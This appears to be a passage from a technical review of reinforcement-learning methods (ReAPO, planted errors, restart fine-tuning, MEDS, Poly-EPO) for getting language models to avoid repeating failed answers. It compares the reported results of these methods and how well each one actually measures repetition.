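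For example, suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 and every later one with probability 0.2. After any failure, the model needs five more attempts on average, so the expected number of failures is 0.6 × 5, or 3. Raising the first attempt's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers this to 2.5. Raising only the second attempt's chance, from 0.2 to 0.3, lowers it to 2.7. Improving the first attempt helps more because every problem has a first attempt, but only 60% need a second.

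The values of c_m are hard to estimate during training, so Dao and colleagues simplify by assuming that a failed attempt affects later ones only through the fact that it failed, and that c_m is the same after any number of failures. Under these assumptions, rewarding each attempt for its own correctness moves the model in the right direction. The practical version differs slightly by limiting the number of attempts and rescaling the rewards.

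Dao and colleagues call the first assumption overly conservative, because a model may learn something useful from a failed attempt. Context contamination also makes the assumption doubtful, because if models copy from their failures, the content of a failed attempt matters and each further failure may make success less likely. ReAPO can still work when the assumptions are false, but the derivation then doesn't guarantee that it minimises the number of failures.

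### What ReAPO's results measure

The main results are for first attempts at seven sets of mathematics and science problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 22.0% after ReAPO and 21.1% after GRPO, and a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 31.0% after ReAPO and 28.8% after GRPO. These scores show that practice at retrying can improve a model's first answers, but they don't measure how well it revises, because the test doesn't let it revise.

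On school mathematics, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with ReAPO did better than one trained with GRPO for twice as many steps and one trained on twice as many independent answers, so more practice alone does not explain the gains. ReAPO matched their best scores with 31% and 39% fewer generated tokens, respectively. A version that gave one reward to the whole conversation also did worse than ReAPO, which supports scoring each attempt separately.

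A smaller part of the study measures repetition directly. During training, the share of second answers that exactly matched the failed first answer quickly fell to near zero. Wrong first answers generated independently matched each other about as often with ReAPO as with GRPO. The model therefore seems to have learned to avoid an answer it had just seen fail, without becoming much more varied in general. This bears on the explanation from concentrated answers, because a model can keep favouring the same few answers and still avoid one of them after being told it was wrong. However, the count covers only final answers, so the model may still have been reusing a faulty method.

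The first attempt and the retry also share one length limit, so a long failed attempt may leave too little room for a proper second one. Near the end of training, more than half of the 4-billion-parameter model's conversations reached that limit under ReAPO, compared with fewer than 10% under GRPO. The reported scores for that model come from step 500. After about step 600, ReAPO's performance declined more sharply than GRPO's.

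Dao and colleagues describe two other methods that assign credit differently. Bensal and colleagues (2025) have the model write a reflection on its failure and, if the next attempt succeeds, reward only the reflection. Ildiz and colleagues (2026) maximise the chance of at least one success within a fixed number of attempts. With two attempts, their method did better than a simpler one that scored each attempt separately, mainly because it corrected more failed first answers. The simpler method succeeded more often on the first attempt. A developer who wants better retries may therefore need a different training goal from one who wants better first answers.

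### Practice with planted errors

Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the training conversations and used RLVR to reward the model for answering correctly anyway. They reported accuracy 43% higher than after plain RLVR when the planted errors appeared as the assistant's earlier answers, and 60% higher when they appeared as the user's suggestion. A version that used DPO instead gained 34% and 35%, respectively, over plain DPO.

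These are relative gains. Averaged over the published scores, accuracy with a wrong suggestion was 52% after the new training and 33% after plain RLVR. With the assistant's earlier mistakes, it was 56% and 41%, a relative gain of 38%, somewhat below the reported 43%. The benefit also varied greatly. Qwen3-4B improved by 18 to 21 points on social reasoning but not at all on the science and general-knowledge questions.

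Some of the improvement may come from a shortcut. The planted answer was always wrong in these tests, so a model could score higher just by avoiding any answer already in the conversation. Gemma-2-2B's results on GPQA, the difficult science questions with four options, fit this explanation. After the new training, it scored 34% with three planted mistakes in its context, close to the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three remaining options. Without the planted mistakes, it scored only 14% on its first attempt. That is below the 25% expected from random guessing, so many of those replies probably contained no valid option, and the planted answers may also have shown the model how to format its reply.

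The gains were much smaller when the errors were the model's own. Nam and colleagues let each trained model make up to three attempts in one conversation, with its earlier answers in the context and no feedback. They tested three models on two sets of questions, and in five of the six comparisons, training with planted errors improved the success rate within three attempts by less than two percentage points over plain RLVR. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on GPQA, where the success rate rose from 27% to 35%.

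Nam and colleagues distinguish between recovering from a bad context and solving a problem that the model couldn't solve before. A model that ignores a random wrong option planted by researchers goes back to its usual answer, which is often right. But if the wrong answer was the model's own first choice, ignoring it is equivalent to starting over, and with the greedy decoding used in this test, the model gives the same answer again. Training can therefore remove the influence of wrong answers in the context without reducing the repetition that occurs when a model strongly favors one answer.

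### Teaching a model to start over

Cheng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach GPT-OSS-20B what to do after checking an earlier draft. The model should solve the problem from the beginning if the draft is wrong and reuse its answer if it is right.

The researchers built the examples from 40,000 mathematics problems that a smaller model solved less than half the time. Five open-weight models wrote the drafts, GPT-OSS-20B checked them, and the researchers kept only the checks with the right verdict. For a wrong draft, they joined the check, a short statement that the model needs to think about the problem again, and a correct solution that GPT-OSS-20B had written without seeing the draft. For a correct draft, they joined the check to a passage that reuses the answer. The final training set contained 40,000 examples of each kind.

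The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of competition problems. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Problems | No draft, before training | Wrong draft, before | Wrong draft, after | Correct draft, before | Correct draft, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 73.1 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 70.3 | 44.9 |
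| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 76.8 | 49.1 |

When the model was given a wrong draft, training recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on AIME 2024 but less than a quarter on the other sets. The clean scores come from the model before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether training also changed the model's ability to solve a problem from scratch.

Better checking would probably improve scores further. When the trained model correctly judged the AIME 2024 draft to be wrong, it scored 52.9%, about the same as the original model without a draft. On HMMT 2025, however, it scored only 45.3% after recognising the error and starting again, still well below the original model's 58.6%.

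The training also made the model 22 to 28 points worse at using correct drafts. If half of all drafts were correct, the two effects would roughly cancel out on AIME 2024, and the trained model would score about ten points lower than the original on each of the other sets. This matters more for an assistant that has to judge its own earlier work, some of which will be worth keeping, than when a program's tests have already shown that the draft is wrong.

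### Rewards for varied approaches

Some researchers try to keep a model's answers from becoming too concentrated during RLVR. Their methods use independent answers instead of retries, so they address what the model does before it sees a failure.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, penalise kinds of error that keep coming back. (This is a different team from the one that developed unary feedback.) Their method, MEDS, tries to recognise when two wrong answers come from similar reasoning:

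1. For each wrong answer, the software records how strongly each of the model's later layers favours the first token of the final answer. This gives a short list of numbers.
2. It compares the list with those from earlier wrong answers to the same question, including answers from previous passes through the training data.
3. It sorts similar lists into clusters and lowers the reward of a wrong answer according to the size of its cluster.

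For two of the three models, the penalty was 0.1 × log(size of cluster + 1), up to a maximum of 0.2. With natural logarithms, an answer in a cluster of two loses 0.11. The penalty reaches its maximum at a cluster of seven, so an error that has occurred a hundred times receives the same penalty as one that has occurred seven times.

The researchers compared MEDS with DAPO, the version of RLVR it builds on, using five sets of mathematics problems. The average chance of a correct answer on a single attempt was higher with MEDS than with DAPO, at 52.5% against 46.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 56.5% against 55.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 66.7% against 63.1% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts was also higher, by 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points. The smallest model had scored 48.4% before training, so part of its gain over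 DAPO came from avoiding the drop that DAPO caused.

MEDS comes closer to detecting repeated approaches than counting identical answers does. In one example, three wrong solutions all ended with the answer 1342, but MEDS put one in a different cluster because its reasoning was different. The clusters are only a rough guide, however. When the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 label 800 wrong answers by type of error, the labels and the clusters agreed on whether two answers belonged together for 61% of pairs. Putting every answer in a single cluster would have given 45% agreement. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a single cluster, it scored 55.1% on single attempts, slightly below DAPO. This suggests that the benefit depends on distinguishing between errors, although differences of about one point could partly be chance.

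Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reward variety in a group of answers. They score each group as

average reward × diversity of strategies

and use another language model to sort the answers by strategy. Because the two parts are multiplied, a group of varied wrong answers scores zero, and a group of correct answers that all use one strategy scores less than an equally accurate group with several.

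The training algorithm forms many groups from the same answers, then gives each answer the average advantage of the groups that contain it. Suppose a model writes four answers. Two are correct and use strategy P, one is wrong and also uses P, and one is wrong but uses a new strategy, Q. The groups are pairs, and diversity is the number of different strategies in a pair divided by two (a simple measure chosen for this example). The average score over the six possible pairs is 0.33. The correct answers get an advantage of 0.08 each, the wrong answer that uses Q gets 0, and the wrong answer that uses P gets −0.17.

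Unlike SCoRe and ReAPO, this method can distinguish a new failed approach from an old one. In some groups, a wrong answer with an unusual strategy can get a positive advantage. This encourages the model to keep working on an approach that hasn't succeeded yet, but it could also encourage unusual strategies that are bad. Orney and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in pass@k on mathematics problems. Pass@k uses independent attempts, so the gains don't show that the model would switch strategy after a failure in the same conversation.

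### Which experiments measured repetition

The next table compares five of the methods. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Method | What training encourages | Model sizes | Evidence on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary feedback | Early success and new final answers | 1 to 7 | Share of distinct answers across turns |
| ReAPO | Correctness of each attempt | 0.6 to 4 | Exact matches with the failed answer |
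| Planted errors | Correct answers despite errors in the context | 2 to 4 | Accuracy only |
| Starting over | A new solution after a wrong draft | 20 | Accuracy only |
| MEDS | Correct answers and fewer recurring kinds of error | 1.7 to 8 | Variety among independent answers |

ReAPO provides the clearest evidence that training can reduce repetition in retries, because it counts only second answers that follow a failure. MEDS uses a more relevant measure, whether the model reuses an approach, but applies it to separately written answers rather than retries. Applying a similar measure to the reasoning in ReAPO's retries would show whether the model had changed its method or only its answer.
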